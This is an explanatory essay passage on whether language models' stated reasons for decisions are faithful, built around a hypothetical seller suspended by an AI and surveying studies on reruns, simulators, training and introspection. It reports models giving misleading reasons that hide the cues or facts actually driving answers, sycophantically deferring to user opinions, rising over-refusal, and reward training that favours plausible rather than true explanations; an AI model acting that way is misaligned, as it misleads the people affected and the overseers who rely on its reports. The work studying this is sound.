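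Newer models still often fail to mention what changed their answers. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the model Qwen on cases where a planted cue had changed the answer. In some cases, the user gave an opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute. In others, an exam question came with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When asked why it had answered as it did, the smaller model mentioned the cue in 1% of the disputes and 9% of the exam questions. The larger model, with about 50 times as many parameters, mentioned it in none of the disputes and 38% of the exam questions.

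Planted cues are a narrow test because the researchers know in advance what to look for. The strongest models also tend to ignore the cues, but a model that ignores a professor's hint might still give Ana the wrong reason for its decision.

### Predicting what the model would do

A more general test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the model would do on altered inputs. If Ana's refunds caused her suspension, someone who knows this should be able to predict that the model would not suspend a similar seller with few refunds. The observer, who can be a person or another model, is called the simulator.

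The test has two stages:

1. The simulator sees the original case, the model's decision and an altered version of the case, and predicts what the model would decide about the altered version.
2. The simulator also sees the model's explanation, and predicts again.

The researchers then run the model on the altered case to find out which predictions were right. The value of the explanation is the gain in accuracy between the two stages. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide this gain by the largest gain that was possible:

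$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation. If a simulator gets 80 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 86 with them, the gain is 6 percentage points and the normalised gain is 6/20, or 30%. A negative result means the explanations misled the simulator.

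The first stage is necessary because the model's decisions in many altered cases are easy to guess without the explanation. If a model suspended a seller for 14 refunds, anyone could predict that it would also suspend her for 40, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped.

### Rerunning Ana's case

Suppose the marketplace has replaced its scoring formula with a language model that reads each seller's file, decides, and writes the notice. It suspends Ana and blames her refunds. To check this, the marketplace runs the model 30 times on each of three versions of her file:

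| Version of Ana's file | Suspensions in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 28 |
| Refunds set to a normal number | 26 |
| Address corrected, so that it no longer matches the banned seller's | 3 |

A simulator who believed the notice would wrongly predict that Ana keeps her account in the second version and loses it in the third. Changing the refunds lowered the suspension rate by 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while correcting the address lowered it by 83. Karvonen and colleagues count a change as having an effect if it moves the rate by at least 50 points, and as having none if it moves the rate by 15 or less. By that standard, the address drove the decision and the refunds did not, so the notice was unfaithful.

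A model's explanations, like its decisions, can vary from run to run, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. If the marketplace had run the corrected file only once, it would have had a one in ten chance of seeing another suspension, and it might then have concluded that the address didn't matter.

The marketplace also needs to check that the model isn't just reacting to any edit. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between candidates and to name something missing from the profile of one they had ruled out. He then added to that profile either a sentence supplying the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In an experiment with three models and 387 cases, the missing fact moved the choice towards the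 rejected candidate more than the irrelevant sentence did. This suggests that the stated reason had some influence on the decision, although the result did not recur with three other models.

In another version of the experiment, the irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile of the candidate the model had named than to the profile of one it hadn't mentioned. So where an edit is made can matter as well as what it says. In Ana's case, the marketplace could make a trivial change to the address, such as shortening "Street" to "St", and check that the model still suspends her about 28 times in 30.

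The rerun test can also miss a real cause. Suppose the refunds and the address match were each enough to get Ana suspended. Changing either one alone would make no difference, so the marketplace might conclude that neither mattered. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when a decision has several independent grounds, correcting one of them doesn't change the outcome. The marketplace would have to change both facts together to detect their effect.

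Ana's results rule out that explanation. The model spared her in 27 of 30 runs when the address was corrected and all 14 refunds were still in the file, so the refunds were rarely enough by themselves. They may still have added a little to the effect of the address, which a fourth version of the file with both facts changed would help measure.

### Can models say where their decisions would change?

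Rerunning a case takes time, so it would be convenient if the model could state what would have changed its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to do this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than \$50,000 a year. It then had to change those facts to flip its prediction. There were only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find the smallest change that worked.

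When the researchers asked for any change that would flip the prediction in the income task, 97% of the answers succeeded, but most changed far more than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 had to say what would have made it value a house at over \$1.5 million. In 46% of cases it described the largest house the task allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, only 36% of the answers in the income task flipped the prediction.

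A model with this weakness might tell Ana that she would have kept her account with no refunds, a different address and ten years of trading, which would be true but useless. Or it might tell her that 13 refunds would have been acceptable, which sounds more helpful but is probably false.

The models didn't seem to be trying to predict themselves. The researchers read 30 of the texts that one model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, wrote while working on the house-price task, and found that it discussed the decision as if another system had made it. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

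Larger models do better on a looser version of the task, in which they edit a text to change their own classification of it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on short texts, such as film reviews. Each doubling of model size was associated with a success rate 12 percentage points higher. This task is easier than finding a numerical cutoff, because replacing "terrible" with "great" can be enough to change how a model classifies a review.

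In the same experiments, asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing made its edits smaller and closer to what human annotators considered important, but the edits flipped fewer predictions. An institution that judges explanations by how sensible they look could therefore choose the less faithful ones.

### Do explanations help anyone predict the model?

The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues used a less demanding test and reached a more favourable result. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. In most tasks, the paired cases were records from real datasets that differed in at most two features. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as simulators.

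Every model's explanations raised the simulators' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. That gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for predictions of diabetes.

These figures are averages, and 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

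People seem to benefit less than AI simulators from a model's explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When volunteers saw GPT-4's explanation of an earlier answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 14 correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

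AI simulators in the same study gained much more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The simulators could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from answering more often. On the questions the volunteers also answered, the AI simulator agreed with them only about 60% of the time, which is not far above chance when there are two possible answers. An AI simulator is therefore a poor stand-in for a suspended seller.

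The form of the explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then used explanations of those answers to predict how the models would answer other questions about the same passages. Some explanations came from the models themselves, and others came from feature attribution, which alters parts of the input to find the most influential ones, much as LIME does.

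| What the simulator received | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A short reason the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word, quoted | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Ana's notice is more like the short reasons a model writes afterwards, which helped much less. The marketplace might do better to quote the line in her file that most influenced the decision than to ask the model for a polished explanation.

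### What could reconcile these results

The two studies led by Harry Mayne set tasks of different difficulty. The 2025 task required a model to state the cutoff at which its answer would change, while the 2026 test gave credit for any hint that improved a prediction. A model may be able to report that age mattered without being able to state the age at which its answer would change. If so, a model's account of what mattered deserves more trust than its account of exactly how much would have to change.

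The results also depend on what the simulator can work out without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested simulators on cases where the model under study was right half the time, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would have predicted the model correctly in only 50% of cases. Some simulators exceeded 70% on several datasets when they had only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. They had apparently made many of the same mistakes as the model, and explanations changed their predictions only slightly. A small gain from an explanation can therefore mean either that the explanation was poor or that the simulator didn't need it.

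A large gain is also ambiguous, because an explanation can contain useful information about the task rather than the model. In the June study by Hong and Roth, giving the simulator the chain of thought of Meta's Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 percentage points. It also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so most of its value evidently came from information about the passage.

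The positive case from Mayne and colleagues has a similar qualification. They replaced some of the models' explanations with explanations from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes achieved normalised gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The difference was consistent, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks, but it was only 2 to 4 percentage points. The substitutes may have worked well because similar models weigh facts in similar ways. If so, substitutes would be least useful when a model decides for an unusual reason, which is when Ana most needs an accurate explanation.

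Routine and odd cases do seem to differ. Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and strange choices in chatbot conversations and found that the two Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not help simulators. They suggest their results may differ from those of the study with the positive result because that study used routine classifications based on short lists of facts. A seller's file may look like one of those lists, but people who appeal are more likely than others to have had something odd go wrong.

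*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of a model's explanations depends heavily on the model and the task. An institution therefore can't show that its model's stated reasons drove a decision just by citing a favorable study. The marketplace would have to test its own model on its own files.

### An automated search for causes

The rerun test can only examine causes that somebody thinks of. The marketplace tried the refunds and the address, but the model might also have reacted to Ana's surname or to the order of the entries in her file. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues built, automates the search:

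1. It runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. An AI agent proposes possible causes and tests them with roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. It collects 30 new responses for each edit and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
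4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion, and the pipeline discards weakly supported ones.

Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

In a case much like Ana's, a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it only 4 times.

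An investigation of this kind cost about \$2 in fees for the investigating models, not counting the cost of running the model under study. That seems affordable for a contested suspension. The measured effect of each edit is more reliable than the investigating agent's written conclusion, which may miss a cause or describe it wrongly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore scored predictions against the measured effects rather than the written conclusions.

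In these experiments, the researchers tested whether looking inside a model helps explain it. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers tried three tools for reading them. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

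A predictor model saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It did this once with only the text and once with each tool. Each score below is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen edit that worked above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores come from 1,294 claims about Gemma.

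| Predictor | Text only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions compared with reading the text, and two made them clearly worse. The tools usually detected both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. In a sample of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder produced an explicit statement of the cause for only three.

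The autoencoder's descriptions can mislead. When a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, Gemma looked up "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The same kinds of tools had worked well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk. Such training can leave concepts in the activations that are absent from the prompt, which makes the quirk easier to spot. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so the concepts behind it don't stand out in the activations.

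The experiment also let the tools read activations but not change them. Changing activations might have revealed more, but it would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to guess. The marketplace has the model and Ana's file, so it is free to run that kind of experiment by editing the file and counting the suspensions. The tools' failure matters more for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. The experiments may be more valuable as training data, since models can learn from them to predict their own behaviour.

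### Faithful reasons that are forbidden or useless

Faithfulness tests compare a stated reason only with the model's behaviour, so somebody still has to compare the reason with the law and the institution's published policy. Suppose a model suspends sellers because they have foreign surnames, and gives that reason in its notices. Someone who read the notices could predict its decisions very well, so the model would get an excellent score for faithfulness.

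Ana's reruns show why that second comparison matters. Even with a normal number of refunds, the address match led to suspension in 26 of 30 runs. If the marketplace's policy treats a shared address only as grounds for a closer look, the model was breaking the policy, and an accurate notice would have given Ana a strong argument. The explanation about refunds hid this from her. Similarly, GPT-5.2 could have explained its choice in the car dilemma faithfully by saying that it prioritized the women, but it would then have had to defend that priority.

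A rerun can help uncover a forbidden reason because it doesn't rely on the model's explanation. The marketplace can change the surname, rerun the cases and count the suspensions. Checking only the cases with misleading explanations would be a poor substitute. Mayne and colleagues found that, in predictions of income, misleading explanations were more common when the altered case had a different education or occupation, but not when it had a different sex or race.

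*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* notes that an explanation can be faithful to the rules behind a decision and still give the person affected no recourse. If Ana's refunds and her address were each enough for a suspension, a notice that mentioned only the address would be accurate but incomplete. She could correct the address and be suspended again because of the refunds.

Ana's task also differs from that of a simulator, who has to predict what the model would do with a hundred altered files. She only needs to notice that her flat number is wrong and know that correcting it would get her account back. Researchers could test whether a notice makes that possible by giving ordinary sellers files with a known mistake and counting how many find it.

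## Training models to state their reasons accurately

Rerunning a case can expose a false reason, but only after the model has given it and somebody has decided to check. If training could make a model's reasons accurate from the start, Ana could rely on her notice without asking anyone to rerun her case. Researchers have tried several training methods, most of which use reruns as training data. In these methods, researchers alter an input, record what the model does, and reward explanations that fit the result.

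### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let a simulator predict their answers to altered questions. One question came from an internet forum. A woman had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and the model had to say whether this was morally unacceptable. The user added that they thought the answer was no. The training has five steps:

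1. The researchers make an altered version of the question. Here they remove the user's opinion.
2. They run the model on both versions. It answered "no" with the opinion and "yes" without it. Its chain of thought called the offence minor and did not say that the opinion had affected the answer.
3. A simulator reads the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts the answer to the altered version. If it predicts wrongly, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. The simulator also makes a prediction without the chain of thought, which shows whether the reasoning helped or misled it.
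4. A copy of the model from before the training rewrites unfaithful reasoning so that it openly states the opinion's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. The researchers train the model to write the faithful reasoning and to avoid the unfaithful reasoning. They repeat the process for up to six rounds.

Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

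$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R \log\left(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r^+$ and $y^+$ are the faithful reasoning and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ are the unfaithful ones. The positive term, on the left, shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write the faithful text. When $R$ is 1, raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the term from 2.30 to 0.11. The negative term shrinks as the unfaithful text becomes less likely, but it has less weight because $\lambda$ is 0.4. Lowering that probability from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the term from 0.92 to 0.04. The probability of a whole paragraph is far smaller than these figures, but the terms move in the same directions. The tiny number $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

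The weight $R$ is 5 when the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one. Simulators rarely guess that a cue changed an answer, so most of the heavily weighted good examples come from cases where the model followed the cue. Training on them teaches the model to report the cue's influence, but also to follow cues. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models and that a higher weight could increase it. A marketplace that carelessly trained its model to report the influence of shared addresses might therefore end up with one that suspends more sellers for sharing an address.

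After training, the model reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes". It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and answered "no". The training made the model's reasoning honest but did not improve its decision. Hase and Potts had aimed only to make the reasoning honest.

### Large gains on planted cues, small gains elsewhere

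Hase and Potts measured success on planted cues with a score that penalises both silence and false confessions:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects. Specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identifies as unaffected. A model would score close to zero if it either never mentioned cues or attributed every answer to one.

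Training raised this score by about 35 points on general exam questions for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. In a test of logical inference, the simulator detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed before the model was trained and 87% afterward, while its false alarms stayed below 3%. The model's explanations also became more open about six kinds of cue that were absent from its training. Asking for honesty achieved much less. When Hase and Potts described the test in another model's instructions, its score rose by 11 points, compared with 36 points from training. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since a small version of the experiment takes about two and a half hours and \$6.25 in fees.

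The method did far worse when a language model wrote the altered questions, for example by swapping in a different substance or asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. On law questions and one set of ethics questions, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning, since the simulator improved whether or not it saw the chain of thought.

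Another experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts rewarded the model for predicting how a cue that was not in the question would affect it. The model could only guess which cue to discuss. It may face the same problem with varied questions, because it can't tell which of many possible changes its reasoning should cover. A notice about Ana's file is easier because the model can see both the refunds and the address. It is harder for the model to explain how it would treat a recall letter she hasn't sent yet.

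Hase and Potts also compared their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, with verbalization fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2025. In verbalization fine-tuning, a judge model picks out reasoning that leaves out a cue's influence, another model rewrites it to mention the cue, and the original model trains on the rewritten text. This method uses no negative examples and doesn't check whether the new text helps anyone predict an answer. It raised the score by 5 points, compared with 27 for Counterfactual Simulation Training. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because Hase and Potts ran the comparison themselves and trained their model on much the same test they used for scoring.

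The training largely failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the question marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score on cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%, but the score on cues against an answer rose only from 53% to 57%. The model learned its training examples perfectly but did not generalise to new questions with the same cues. This matters for decisions about people because claims are often rejected on this kind of evidence. If a caseworker writes "medical letter unreliable" in a benefits file, a trained model might reject the claim because of the note and not mention it.

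### Learning to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE, the automated search for causes in chatbot conversations, to get more varied training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and a proposed edit to the prompt, and trained it to say yes or no when asked whether the edit would change its behaviour. They had already run each edit, so they knew the right answer. They trained the smaller of their two Qwen models on about 37,000 of these questions and the larger on about 40,000.

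They then tested the models on planted cues, which they had not trained them to detect. Half of the cues had changed the model's answer and half had not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These accuracies follow from the error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report:

| Who predicted whether the cue mattered | User's opinion about a dispute | Hint in an exam question |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen, before training | 50% | 50% |
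| Smaller Qwen, after training | 87% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about the smaller Qwen | 78% | 83% |
| Larger Qwen, before training | 50% | 59% |
| Larger Qwen, after training | 56% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about the larger Qwen | 65% | 80% |

Both models improved on a kind of test they had not been trained on, which earlier methods had not achieved. They also improved on new conversations, including some from an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour, where they did about as well as Opus. The larger model scored modestly on disputes and almost never answered yes, but it ranked the cases better than its accuracy suggests, so the score understates what it had learned.

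An institution with access to its model doesn't need such predictions, because it can make the edit and see whether and how the model's output changes. But a trained model could, with little computation, suggest which of a hundred facts in Ana's file are worth testing.

Ana needs an explanation rather than a yes or no, and training models to give explanations worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to explain in full what had caused a behaviour and which experiments supported that explanation. The larger model's accuracy at identifying when a planted cue had driven its answer rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model did not improve. In disputes, its explanations cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% where it had not.

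The trained explanations helped weak simulators predict what the models would do in new conversations, but they misled strong ones. The explanations named specific edits that they said would change the behaviour, and many of these predictions were wrong. A strong simulator could already learn a good deal from the conversation itself, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make its predictions worse. A detailed but mistaken account of Ana's case might mislead an experienced reviewer in the same way.

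Training data quality may explain part of the difference. The yes-or-no answers came from measurements, while the full accounts came from an investigating model that sometimes missed causes. If so, an institution should train its model on individual tested claims before asking it for complete explanations.

### Describing a rule instead of a single decision

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) worked on how a model describes its general rules. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B how it handled a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately gave it requests of that type. A panel of judges, all played by the same model, scored whether each response followed the stated rule. Training could then change the description to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the description, or both.

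To test the descriptions, Google's Gemini read each one and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the description was true. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after the researchers trained its descriptions. It still answered 99% of the requests that the descriptions said it would answer.

Training the behaviour instead reduced the success rate of attempts to extract harmful content from 15% to 0.5%. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, and the model's descriptions predicted its behaviour no better than before. Training both together gave results in between.

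An institution whose model departs from its published policy could use either kind of training, to correct the public description or to make the model comply. A marketplace may choose between them, but an agency applying a statute can't rewrite the law, so it has to change the model's behaviour. The agency would still be wise to get an accurate description of that behaviour first, because the description might show that past claimants are owed a new decision.

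The easiest way to make a rule agree with behaviour is to make the rule vague. In early attempts, the models often described every one of their rules as "be safe". Pres and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for specific conditions and by giving the judges conflicting ethical outlooks, so that they would disagree about a vague rule. The method also needs examples on both sides of a rule, so it worked less well on a Qwen model that refused almost nothing and gave no evidence about when it would refuse. The researchers did not test requests designed to make a model break its stated rule, which a fraudster would try.

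### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can change how it behaves, so it may learn to describe decisions it would no longer make. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using correct explanations of the original model's behaviour. They also penalised the model for departing from that behaviour, but its behaviour still changed somewhat.

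When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for personal disputes and 63% for refusals, although nobody had given it explanations of the new behaviour. When the researchers removed the penalty, the drift grew and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

In another experiment, researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. For 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions, the model correctly explained how cues had affected the answer, although its training included no explanations for those answers.

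The effect required at least 70% of the training examples to match the model's current behaviour, as the researchers found by deliberately corrupting some of them. Each model learned only one narrow task with a known cue. The behaviour changed during the same training run that taught the explanations, so an agency whose supplier updates the model a year later can't assume that the explanations will still be accurate.

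### Do models have inside knowledge of themselves?

A model might explain itself well because it can draw on its own internal state, which researchers call privileged access, or because it has learned from examples how similar models tend to behave, which an outsider could also learn. To tell these apart, researchers train two models on the same evidence about one of them and test which better predicts that model's behavior.

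Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with a Llama and a Qwen model of similar size. They trained each to describe what features inside a model respond to, how an output changes when researchers replace some of the model's activations, and how an answer changes without a hint. Llama described its own features better than Qwen could. On activations unlike those in training, it even did better than a Llama almost nine times its size. The table shows how often the predictions in the other two tasks were exactly right:

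| What the predictor had to foresee | Model it was about | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing activations | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of replacing activations | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |

The last row is awkward because Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Li and colleagues point out that each model still predicted itself better than it predicted the other, and they suggest that Llama was weak at this task. But Ana needs the best available explanation of the model that suspended her, so if that model were Llama, she should ask Qwen. Removing a hint is also the task most like Ana's case, because it concerns a fact in the input rather than the model's internal workings.

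Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction. They trained the same pair of model families on 23,944 examples about each model, and the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model itself did. They suggest that a model's privileged access to itself may be fragile, or may appear only after the model has learned the basics of a task, which takes longer when the examples are varied.

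Guo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using a different method. Their model described its current behaviour better than the behaviour it had learned to describe, which they take as evidence of a possibly stronger kind of privileged access. When they replaced activations inside the model, changes that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty on drift.

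These findings are compatible because the evidence for self-knowledge comes mainly from narrow tasks, while the evidence against it comes from a broad one. Disputed decisions are more like the broad task, since nobody knows in advance which fact mattered. For now, the fact that a model is explaining its own decision is a poor reason to trust the explanation.

This may help people who challenge decisions. If an outside model can learn to explain a model equally well, a regulator or a sellers' association could train one instead of depending on an explanation from the system that made the decision. The marketplace would have to supply the results of enough reruns, and new results whenever it changed its model. Explanations that follow a model's behaviour would help most after such a change.

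### Accurate reports of bad reasons

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide complaints, and the model rejects a cleaner's complaint about an unauthorised payment. Her notice could say that she had not provided enough evidence. If the model had actually discounted her account because of her job, she might spend weeks looking for more evidence and it would make no difference. A notice that said "I relied on the complainant's job title" would embarrass the bank but be far more useful to her. She could point out that the policy on unauthorised payments doesn't mention jobs, and ask the bank to rerun her complaint with "solicitor" in place of "cleaner".

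MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* uses a similar example, a model that changes its medical diagnosis to suit the user when the clinical evidence supports a different one. The model would have to report that habit to describe itself accurately. A doctor who read the report would know to ignore the diagnosis, whereas a polished summary of the symptoms might convince her that the diagnosis was right.

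An accurate reason isn't always enough to contest a decision. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that explaining how a system reached a decision does not show whether it followed the relevant rules. So the cleaner also needs the bank's published policy. A reason such as "Complaints like yours usually fail" could be accurate, and even help a simulator predict the model's decisions, without mentioning anything she could dispute.

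The training methods above reward a model for explaining only the changes that researchers tested. If researchers never change the job listed in a file, the training doesn't reward the model for mentioning jobs. An institution that wants reasons people can contest should therefore alter the details people would want to challenge. It could correct errors in the records, add missing documents, and change characteristics that the law or its policy says must not count. Wrong data, neglected evidence and forbidden reasons are among the strongest grounds for reversing a decision.

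### Rewarding explanations that people like

Companies often train language models on people's preferences. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, warn that this can make explanations less reliable, because the reward model favours reasoning that appears to meet people's preferences, whether or not that reasoning produced the answer. They propose giving the reward model information about what actually caused the answer.

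Suppose the marketplace asks staff to rate two notices for a seller who was suspended because of her surname. One cites a "pattern of refunds" and gets 4 out of 5 for professionalism, while the other says that the surname mattered and gets 1. Training on these ratings teaches the model to hide the surname's role, even if every rater acts in good faith. A simulator would rank the honest notice higher, because only that notice lets it predict that the seller would have kept her account under another name.

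The marketplace could do even more damage by rewarding notices that lead to fewer appeals. Explanations seem to make people less inclined to appeal, and a model could exploit that effect to earn the reward. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that agencies using AI to explain their decisions need safeguards against manipulation from within, so that explanations give the actual reasons rather than justifications meant to discourage appeals. It adds that explanations written by people have the same problem, and that courts can do little about it because they can't easily see how an official reasoned. Institutions have a better chance of addressing the problem in a model because they can rerun it.

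Some people want an explanation so that they can decide not to appeal. In workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal", while others expected that an explanation might show they had no reason to appeal. A good notice serves both groups. A training signal based on satisfaction or the number of appeals doesn't distinguish people who were right not to appeal from people who dropped a good case because of the notice.

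### Training for justified challenges

Training could instead reward explanations that help people overturn wrong decisions. No published study appears to have trained or scored a model on whether the people affected win justified challenges. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) notes that researchers on explainable AI have paid little attention to how explanations could support challenges in practice. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) reviews experiments on appeals, but these measure whether people perceive a process as fair. The paper also examines real challenges through interviews with American public defenders who contest AI evidence, but it doesn't score a model's explanations.

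A score of this kind would have to count mistakes in both directions, or a model could do well by helping everyone win. The marketplace's threshold of 0.80 treats a wrongful suspension as four times as bad as a missed fraudster, so it could use the same ratio:

$$\text{cost} = 4 \times (\text{honest sellers still suspended}) + (\text{fraudsters reinstated})$$

Suppose an AI agent suspends 1,000 sellers, of whom 140 are honest. With a vague notice, 56 honest sellers and 17 fraudsters win their appeals. With a specific notice, 84 honest sellers and 26 fraudsters win. If leaving an honest seller suspended counts as four times as bad as reinstating a fraudster, the specific notice is better even though it lets more fraudsters back in, because it reduces the weighted total of errors from 353 to 250.

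The marketplace doesn't know which sellers are honest, so researchers would have to plant mistakes in realistic files and ask people to challenge the decisions. This would be slower and more expensive than using a simulator. The results would also depend on the reviewers, because even a perfect notice can't help someone whose reviewer rejects every appeal. Training on planted mistakes could also prove as narrow as training on planted cues, since a model might learn to point out wrong flat numbers and little else. Researchers would need to keep some kinds of mistake out of the training and test whether people could still find them.

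## Deciding by explicit arguments that people can challenge

Even after training, a model's decision may not follow from the reasons it states. Some researchers avoid this problem by having a language model propose and score arguments for and against a decision, then using a fixed formula to compute the decision from the scores. If Ana asked why the marketplace had suspended her, it could show her the arguments and the calculation, which she could redo herself.

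### How a formula weighs arguments

These systems store the arguments in a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. It is quantitative because each argument has a number, and bipolar because arguments can support each other as well as attack each other. It has four parts:

$$Q = \langle A, R^-, R^+, \tau \rangle$$

Here $A$ is the set of arguments, $R^-$ records which arguments attack which, and $R^+$ records which support which. The function $\tau$ gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. The arguments form a tree, with the proposed decision as the root argument.

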